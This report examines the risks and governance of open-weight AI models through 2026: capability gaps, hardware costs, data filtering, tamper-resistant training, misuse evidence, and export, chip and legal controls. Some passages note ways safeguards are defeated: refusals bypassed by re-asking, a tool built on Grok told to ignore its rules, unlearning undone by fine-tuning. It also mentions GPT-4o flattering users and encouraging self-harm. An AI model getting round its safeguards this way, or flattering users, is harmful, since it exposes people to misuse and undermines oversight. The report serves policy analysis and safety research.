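Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of general ability. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open models trailed the best hosted ones by an average of three months. Its average for the period since January 2026 is four months.

The gap in cybersecurity skills seems to be wider. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two leading open models with a series of older hosted ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the gap at four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

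UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suited someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest required about ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as two hosted models released four months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a hosted model released five months before it.

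The institute also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a second-tier Anthropic model released seven months earlier, so it lagged on this test by more than the headline range. UK AISI gave these results less weight than those from the short tasks because the network had no defenders and it had only a few such networks.

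The estimate covers how open models caught up with hosted models from before spring 2026. In April, two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that UK AISI had ever seen. The institute warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would make the same jump.

They had not done so by July, when UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers also asked models to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser.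 The best American models, with their outer safeguards off, managed to run code of their choice in 20 cases on average, while K3 did not manage it in any.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer estimate for cyber skills, from October 2026.

| Estimate | Ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
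| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The table suggests that an open model can be close to the best hosted models at ordinary work but further behind at hacking. It does not prove that the cyber gap widened again in the second half of 2026, because the two organisations use different tests.

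Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fits that pattern. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. Moonshot still places Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the best hosted models at exploiting software flaws.

Other open models are well behind K3.1 Pro. *开放权重模型比较*, a November 2026 comparison of open-weight models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives K3.1 Pro 46 points for overall ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 33, GLM-5.3 has 32, and Qwen3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, has 20. The leading open models were much closer together in April, when the firm's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave the top three 52 to 54 points and the best hosted model 60. The firm has since changed its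 tests, so the April and November scores are not comparable. But a claim that open models are only a few months behind hosted ones now depends heavily on one model, K3.1 Pro, which is also among the hardest to run.

### Personal computers or minicomputers?

Running a model requires enough memory to hold its weights, which is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers have usually trained language models with two bytes per weight. Users can round the weights to half a byte each, which makes the model somewhat less accurate, and some developers now publish their weights in that form.

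Qwen3.8 27B has 27 billion weights. They take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is too much for most laptops, and 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte each.

| Model | Weights | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each | Hardware that can hold the smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | A laptop with 24 GB of memory |
| GPT-OSS-120B | About 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB |
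| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight such chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so a machine with only enough memory for the weights has too little to run it.

Memory also affects speed. A computer running Qwen3.8 27B has to read all of the model's weights to produce each token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. A laptop that reads 150 gigabytes a second could therefore produce at most about 11 tokens a second from the 13.5-gigabyte version, which is fast enough for a conversation but slow for a long programming job. Most of the largest models reduce computation by using only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, but the computer still needs memory for all of them because the next token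 may use different ones.

The personal machines that *OpenJarvis* priced can run a model the size of GPT-OSS-120B. IBM's first PC cost roughly $5,700 in 2026 money, which is within the price range of these machines, so models of this size run on something like a personal computer.

The hardware for running a model with a trillion weights is closer in price to a minicomputer than to a personal computer. In 2025 a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory sold for about $30,000, and a server with eight of them for about $300,000, while the PDP-8 minicomputer cost roughly $190,000 in today's money. A company department or a university laboratory could buy such a server, but few individuals could.

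People can rent the server, so the comparison with minicomputers fails in one respect. In 2025 cloud companies typically charged $2 to $4 an hour for each chip. At those prices, running a trillion-weight model costs $16 to $32 an hour, or about $800 to $1,500 for a weekend, and running Kimi K3 costs about three times as much.

Most people can pay even less by using a company that already hosts the open model. Artificial Analysis lists 18 such services for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 29 for GLM-5.3. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens of work on The Last Ones would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

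Abilities that first require expensive hardware soon become available on consumer hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of six to twelve months earlier. That estimate relied on standard tests, which developers of small models may train specifically to do well on, so the lag in everyday use is probably longer. But small models are clearly improving. In the November 2026 comparison, Qwen3.8 27B scored higher than two other recent open models with 375 billion and 501 billion weights.

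If these lags continue, a new dangerous ability would appear first in a hosted model, several months later in an open model that needs a rented server, and perhaps a year after that in a model that runs on a good home computer. The expense of running large models therefore gives defenders extra time, but it is a temporary obstacle, like the export thresholds that officials kept raising in the 1990s.

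### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The refusals that developers train into released weights give little protection. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards were possibly harder to bypass with clever prompts than those of other Chinese open models, but added that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway. A model's lack of the knowledge needed for a harmful task seems to be the hardest obstacle to remove.

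A developer can create that ignorance by filtering dangerous material out of the text before training begins. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons in several experiments. O'Brien's team trained models on filtered text, then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training. This worked much less well than it did on models whose developers had added safeguards at the end. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

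These models had only about seven billion weights, and nobody knows whether a larger model, which learns more from each document, would need much stricter filtering. Filtering seems to work only for some kinds of danger. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can prevent a model from learning about a whole technical field, but has not lastingly changed attitudes, such as a willingness to be abusive. It was also ineffective in OpenAI's tests with gpt-oss, the pair of open models that includes GPT-OSS-120B. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of each filter matter a lot, but developers seldom publish them.

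Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it. A user could connect it to a search engine or paste in a scientific paper. Filtering is therefore more useful against people who depend on the model for expertise than against those who already know what to look for.

Hacking is a harder subject to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. The filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

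This was a weaker measure than filtering from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. The extra training also made the model better at programming, and some of that skill probably carried over to finding flaws. Moonshot published both scores, so outsiders can see how little the measure achieved.

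### Training that resists later changes

Some researchers are trying to make a finished model's safeguards so hard to remove that an attacker would save little by starting from that model rather than training a new one. Others use "unlearning", further training meant to remove the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject.

Neither method is reliable yet. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods with very little further training on unrelated material. That material could not have taught the model the dangerous subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Developers' tests of how long a safeguard will last can also make it look stronger than it is.

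Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard, and think the realistic aim is to make removal take a lot of work. Raffel had much the same aim. That would deter many people, but one skilled team can do the work once and share the altered model with everyone else. Software publishers had the same problem in the 1980s, when thousands of people could use one person's program for copying protected disks.

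Users can also weaken a safeguard by accident. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data made models more likely to answer harmful requests. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could weaken its safeguards without knowing it. The hospital can reduce this risk by testing the model again after each change, but the original developer cannot make the hospital do this.

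Two more ambitious ideas are at an early stage. Researchers have trained small models to store certain abilities in a separate part, which the developer could leave out of the released version. Others propose encrypting the weights so that a model runs only after authorised decryption, perhaps with keys in the chip. This is similar to the plug-in lock that Autodesk sold with AutoCAD, and chip makers would have to cooperate. Nobody has shown that it works with a model as large as Kimi K3.

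### Testing gpt-oss against a hostile user

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with published weights since GPT-2. The company knew that users could retrain the model, so testing only the release version would not have shown the worst they could do with it. Before the release, its researchers therefore fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields and compared the result with other models.

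For biology, OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as an agent on hacking competitions, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. In neither field did the altered model do as well as o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for serious danger. OpenAI thought gpt-oss might let people do slightly more in biology than other open models did, but would not substantially advance the frontier. The company used these results in deciding to release the model.

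According to Zhang, GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on biology questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of a human expert's estimated score. These results supported OpenAI's view that its release would add little, but they also show that open models had come close to expert level in small steps.

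OpenAI's method improved on testing only the version with its safeguards intact, but it could not show what a better attacker would achieve or what people would do with methods developed later. Those questions matter more when a developer cannot correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o because the update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage some to harm themselves. OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-OSS-120B in this way, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

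### Stricter limits before release

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It adapts more general guidelines for AI developers, which rely on measures such as customer identity checks, filters and monitoring. Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight developers have to set stricter limits before release, because they lose these controls afterwards.

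Suppose a developer considers a hosted model too dangerous if it can guide a beginner through a certain kind of attack. The developer can test the model as customers will receive it, with refusals and filters working. Under the framework, the developer of an open model would instead have to assess how much help a well-funded team could get from the weights after fine-tuning them. It would also have to set the limit lower, because more people could misuse the model and nobody could revoke their access.

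Tse and colleagues want developers to consider together where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Their framework uses the answers to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. A developer can publish a green model in full. It should begin with limited access to a yellow model, for example for approved researchers, or keep the model behind an API while deciding what to do. It should not publish a red model. If a developer discovers after publication that its model belongs in the red zone, the framework offers only measures that others, such as the websites that distribute altered copies, would have to take.

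The scheme's weakness is that it does not say how much stricter the limits should be. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each of the four matters, which leaves a developer free to reach the answer it wants. Z.AI, which publishes some of the strongest open models, has a commercial interest in that answer, but it has accepted in writing that it should sometimes withhold a model.

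*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 in training for finding security flaws, which also made it much better at exploiting them. Z.AI held back the weights while it let selected security firms test the model, widened access through an API, and finished its safety tests. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The delay gave some defenders a head start, but the published model could still produce such attacks. Browser makers can reduce the danger by sending out updates sooner after they publish a fix.

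Tse and colleagues also argue that hardware limits misuse of the largest models. Running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and skill, so they expect the risk to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. This argument is more persuasive for fine-tuning than for running a model, because fine-tuning usually needs more memory. At 2025 rental prices, a small criminal group could afford the hardware to run Kimi K3 for a weekend. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge elsewhere in the framework that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have removed them themselves.

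### Harm, and how much of it openness caused

The clearest documented harm is sexual imagery. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Much of this harm results from openness, because the people who make these images rely on versions fine-tuned for the purpose, which a hosted provider would not knowingly offer.

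Hosted models can cause similar harm when their owners set weak rules. In January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's hosted model, to make large numbers of sexual images of real people, including some of children. xAI restricted the feature after governments protested, but no developer could have restricted the image models already on abusers' own computers.

The evidence on cybercrime is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues mention open models that people have fine-tuned for malicious tasks, and thousands of text models with their safeguards removed. The number of models without safeguards is weak evidence of crime, because many people want an unrestricted model for writing fiction or because refusals irritate them. Criminals also use hosted models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two tools that criminals were selling under the name WormGPT. One ran on an open-weight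 model from the French company Mistral, and the other appeared to be Grok with instructions to ignore its rules.

Some of the most detailed accounts of AI misuse come from companies that host their models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that it had closed their accounts. Anthropic could describe the campaign because it had the logs. If the hackers had run an open model on their own servers, investigators might have seen only the break-ins. A count of known cases will therefore understate open models' role in misuse, and nobody has a good way to correct for this.

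The evidence on biological weapons still consists mainly of tests such as OpenAI's, which show what a model can explain but not whether a person could use the explanation to make a weapon.

### Benefits for defenders, researchers and privacy

Defenders can run an open model on their own systems without sending details of a weakness to another company. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used open-weight models to help fend off an attack in 2026. This is a single case, and Hugging Face has more expertise in such models than almost any other organisation. But other organisations could benefit too, since an attack often leaves defenders with malicious code to examine, and a hosted model's filters might block that work.

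The benefit to research is better established. Some questions about how a model works require direct access to its weights. UK AISI uses open models for some of its safety research, and Casper and colleagues point to independent safety studies that became possible after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Outsiders could also fine-tune gpt-oss to check OpenAI's conclusions, which they could not do in the same way with o3.

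Privacy is one of the main reasons businesses give for running a model themselves. An enthusiastic article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), says that local use matters greatly to organisations with sensitive data. It describes how BOE, a display maker, combined an open model with data from its production lines to find and repair defects. Running a model locally does improve privacy, even if no study has measured it, because a provider cannot leak records it never received.

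Open weights also let people adapt a model to needs that a large provider might neglect. In late 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of Sea-Lion, its model for South-East Asian languages, that was based on Alibaba's Qwen. It could have fine-tuned a hosted model for some of this work, but would then have depended on the provider to keep that model available. With its own copy of the weights, the programme can use the same version for as long as it has computers to run it.

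## 2025 and 2026: where governments and companies now try to control open models

Customers of a hosted model can lose access to it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. They were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*.

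If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, it could have shut down its own service, but every copy on someone else's computer would have kept working. To control an open model, governments and companies have to act on the people and businesses around it, such as the developer before release, chip and hosting suppliers, and customers.

### The order to switch off Fable and Mythos

The government believed it had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any workaround. A newsletter from the law firm Steptoe adds that in one case the model also showed how someone could exploit a flaw. Outsiders could not easily judge how serious the problem was, because Anthropic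 had a large business at stake and the department's letter did not detail its concern. When Fable returned, all users had to use it with a new safety filter, which the department's own AI laboratory had tested.

The department had used a power that lets it tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it needs a licence to export something. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay from that month, gives reasons to doubt that this power covers a hosted model. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But users of a hosted model receive only its answers, not its weights or code, and the department had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

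The department might reply that a foreign company could collect enough answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rule on foreigners inside the country does not cover compiled programs, even though a skilled person can, with much effort, work out the source code from them. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued over the order.

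Export rules treat published weights differently. Giving someone a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology, but the rules exempt software that is already widely available. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful models, and it too exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, which nobody had enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) completed the repeal in November 2026.

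Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have published weights, but only at the right "chokepoints", where something has to pass through a small number of people or companies. The chips that train and run large models have such chokepoints, but published weights don't, because anyone can copy them.

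### The developer's decision to publish

Before an open model is published, its developer holds the only copies, so a rule can still stop it from spreading. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It exempts open models from some duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations.

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Most open models | Open models with systemic risk |
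|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training material | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documents for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |

Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights for each token, so a model of that design would pass the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so the largest open models probably pass the threshold and have all six duties. Some may not qualify for the exemption anyway because of their licences. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and under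 the European Commission's guidelines a model with such limits does not count as open.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to withdraw or recall a model. A hosted provider could comply with such an order within hours, but the developer of an open model could do little more than take down its own download page. The duty to test is more useful, provided the developer tests the model before publishing it. A foreign developer with little business in Europe may not take the threat of a fine or a recall very seriously.

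The United States has no equivalent federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their effect on open models would depend mainly on when the regulator acted. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, early enough to keep dangerous weights private. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and an order to block a model would come too late if the weights were already public.

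The third proposal, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. With an open model, a court might first have to decide who was responsible, the developer or someone who had fine-tuned a copy. All three proposals would be hard to enforce against a laboratory in Beijing. Until one of them passes, American developers of open models mostly rely on their own judgement, as Z.AI does under its voluntary framework.

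### Chips and cloud computing

Chinese companies train most of the strongest open models and want American chips to do it. The Commerce Department already restricted sales of the best chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent similar chips in another country and use them remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule in November 2026 to prevent this.

Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate who ultimately owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also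 need a licence, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. American companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Commerce Department is still taking comments and could change the rule.

The rule revives a practice from the 1980s, when foreign buyers of American supercomputers had to accept limits on who could use them. Data centres now have to apply a similar test to their customers. Data centres can probably do this more easily, because large training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks and the customer has to pay for them.

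Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers chips the best place to act. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he argued that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States can. He wrote that keeping American chips from Chinese developers would also indirectly reduce misuse by hampering the training of models that US law cannot reach. He acknowledged that smuggling is "rampant".

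Limits on training do not affect models that developers have already published. This rule does not concern customers such as a small criminal group that rents three servers to run Kimi K3 for a weekend. Restrictions may also speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, as earlier restrictions encouraged India to build its own parallel computers. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's newest model running on their products on the day it came out.

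### Download sites, hosting firms and payment companies

Most people get open models from a few websites, which can refuse to carry some of them. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people in May 2025. Payment companies had pressed it to tighten its rules, but its card processor still dropped it that month because it allowed explicit images. The ban removed thousands of models that people had used to make sexual images without consent. But 404 Media reported in July that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

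Civitai's case also shows the problems with relying on payment companies. They can act faster than a legislature and in many countries at once, but they may cut off lawful material too, and the people affected have no court to appeal to. Payment companies also have influence only over websites that need money, and none over people who share a file directly between their own computers.

Hosting firms have more information, because they can check accounts, filter requests and keep logs. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse. But a rule followed by only a few of the 18 services that offer Kimi K3.1 Pro would mostly move the misuse elsewhere.

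In July 2026 the Trump administration reportedly considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The order could have led large cloud companies to drop the models altogether, which would have considerably harmed lawful customers, while hosts in other countries continued to offer them. Congress had passed nothing similar by September, when Sharma wrote that every restriction it had enacted worked through the government's own purchasing.

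### Government purchasing and business customers

Governments can refuse to buy a product without proving that anyone misused it. In December 2025 the annual US defence budget bill required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Other rules cover federal contracts and devices that state governments own. Employers can set similar rules for work computers.

A buyer can enforce this kind of rule only if it knows which model it is using. Companies often fine-tune an open model and sell it under another name. Singapore's programme did this with Sea-Lion and disclosed the original model, but another supplier might not. The rule also protects only the buyer. It can keep a Chinese model away from military files, but it does not stop a criminal from using the same model to attack a hospital.

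Sharma, a law professor and one of Nobel's co-authors, compares these rules with the American effort to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from rural telephone networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion, approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work was still unfinished after six years. She thinks weights are different because customers can keep a copy forever and, for now, can switch to another model fairly easily. In her view, countries are more likely to become dependent on the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that come with a Chinese model, and on the supplier's next release.

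### Laws on harmful use

Laws against a harmful act apply wherever the model ran. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Companies that break the Act's bans risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover or €35 million, even if the model is openly licensed.

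This lets regulators act against businesses that sell apps built on open image models. The AI Act generally does not regulate purely personal use of AI, so running the same models at home is mainly a matter for national criminal law.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, many websites have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Prosecutors do not have to show which model produced the image.

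These laws work only if someone notices the harm and identifies the person responsible, which is easier when an image is published than when it never leaves its maker's computer. They are also poorly suited to rare but catastrophic harm, because punishing the person responsible for an epidemic would not undo it. For ordinary fraud and abuse, they are probably the controls that open weights weaken least, though police may no longer have a provider's logs as evidence.

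### The dispute over Chinese models

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. American officials were already accusing Chinese laboratories of building their models by distilling American ones. Besides the order on hosting, they considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may supply only under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were also possible. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, while the government was still deciding.

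The industry letter that Microsoft published on 24 July argued against broad restrictions. Its signers wrote that open models let customers control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They accepted that altered versions of released models are hard to trace. They asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying through distillation, because developers also use distillation legitimately.

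Many signers had money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI run open models for paying customers. If the model is free, customers have more to spend on everything needed to run it. DoorDash and Uber also signed, and companies like them benefit from cheaper models.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers and noted that OpenAI had joined late. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI among the opponents of open models. Google also signed. Both companies earn their money mainly from hosted models, but signing required little of them because the letter did not commit anyone to publish weights.

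Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals or foreign armies, and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. He wanted chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or hosted.

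Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he wrote, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He admitted that the opposite might be true and said tests should settle the question. His position fits Anthropic's commercial interests, because companies that sell hosted models would have fewer rivals if open models often failed the tests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this concern by exempting less capable models from startups and universities.

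An August article on Tech Policy Press took a similar position. It called a ban a "terrible idea" but said that rejecting one did not exempt open models from the duty to reduce risks. Other critics were more concerned about investment than misuse. One argued that open models discourage investment in better ones because developers cannot easily profit from what they give away. Truth on the Market replied that this argument was based on a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

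By September the government had considered a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairmen called using them a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American alternatives.

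Amodei and the chairmen were partly talking about different dangers. Amodei was right that restricting businesses would do very little to stop criminals. The chairmen were worried about the businesses themselves, which might come to depend on a Chinese supplier or run a model with hidden weaknesses. A purchasing rule can reduce that risk, but a company that gives up a cheap open model may have to send its data to a hosted provider and pay more.

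### Releases could stop without a ban

The supply of open models depends on developers continuing to publish them. A May 2026 blog post, summarised in daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, reported that Meta had stopped releasing the weights of its newest models, Alibaba was keeping more of its own behind an API, and Moonshot and Mistral had added restrictions to their licences. The post compared open models to generic medicines, which keep down the prices of branded ones.

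The trend did not last, at least among Western companies. Mozilla reported in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights. Capelouto (2026) reported in *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* that several Western firms had released open models in a single week that autumn. These companies can stop releasing open models whenever their interests change, and their customers have no right to the next version.

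China's government might also stop releases. It is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models, partly mirroring what Washington has tried. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that both governments had signalled plans to rein in open models. Observers have predicted Chinese restrictions since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but the releases "have kept coming", as Webster (2026) pointed out in August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro that autumn.

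Other governments would also be harmed if open-model releases stopped. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from an existing open model and another 4 do so for part of their work. These projects could keep using the weights they have, but their models would slowly fall behind.

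### Whether weights are speech

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The appeals panel in *Bernstein* considered source code, which programmers can read, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights that way. Weights may still count as speech because researchers publish them so that others can check their findings, and because they produce text on almost any subject.

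A more recent case favours the government. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a dispute over files for 3D-printing guns, a federal appeals court ruled in February 2026 that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose. The ruling binds only federal courts in the circuit that includes New Jersey, and a model developer could argue that its weights have an expressive purpose.

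Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, seek a court's approval for any lasting ban, and prove that the film was not protected. A similar system for weights would need clear criteria, a deadline and a prompt decision by a judge.

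These requirements would also address much of Anthropic's complaint about the June order. The company said government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts. But a short deadline favours publication. OpenAI had to retrain gpt-oss before it could estimate what a hostile user might do with it. A regulator would need time for similar tests, and if it missed the deadline, nobody could recall the weights once they were published.

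Sharma doubts that an outright ban on downloading foreign models would be lawful. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. The ruling protected readers in the United States, whatever rights the foreign authors had. A ban would also be hard to enforce against people who share files privately.

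### Rewards for safer open models

Some proposals would steer users towards open models that have passed safety tests. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) suggests that Congress grant the leading laboratories a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats such as distillation. In return, any laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open versions of its models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

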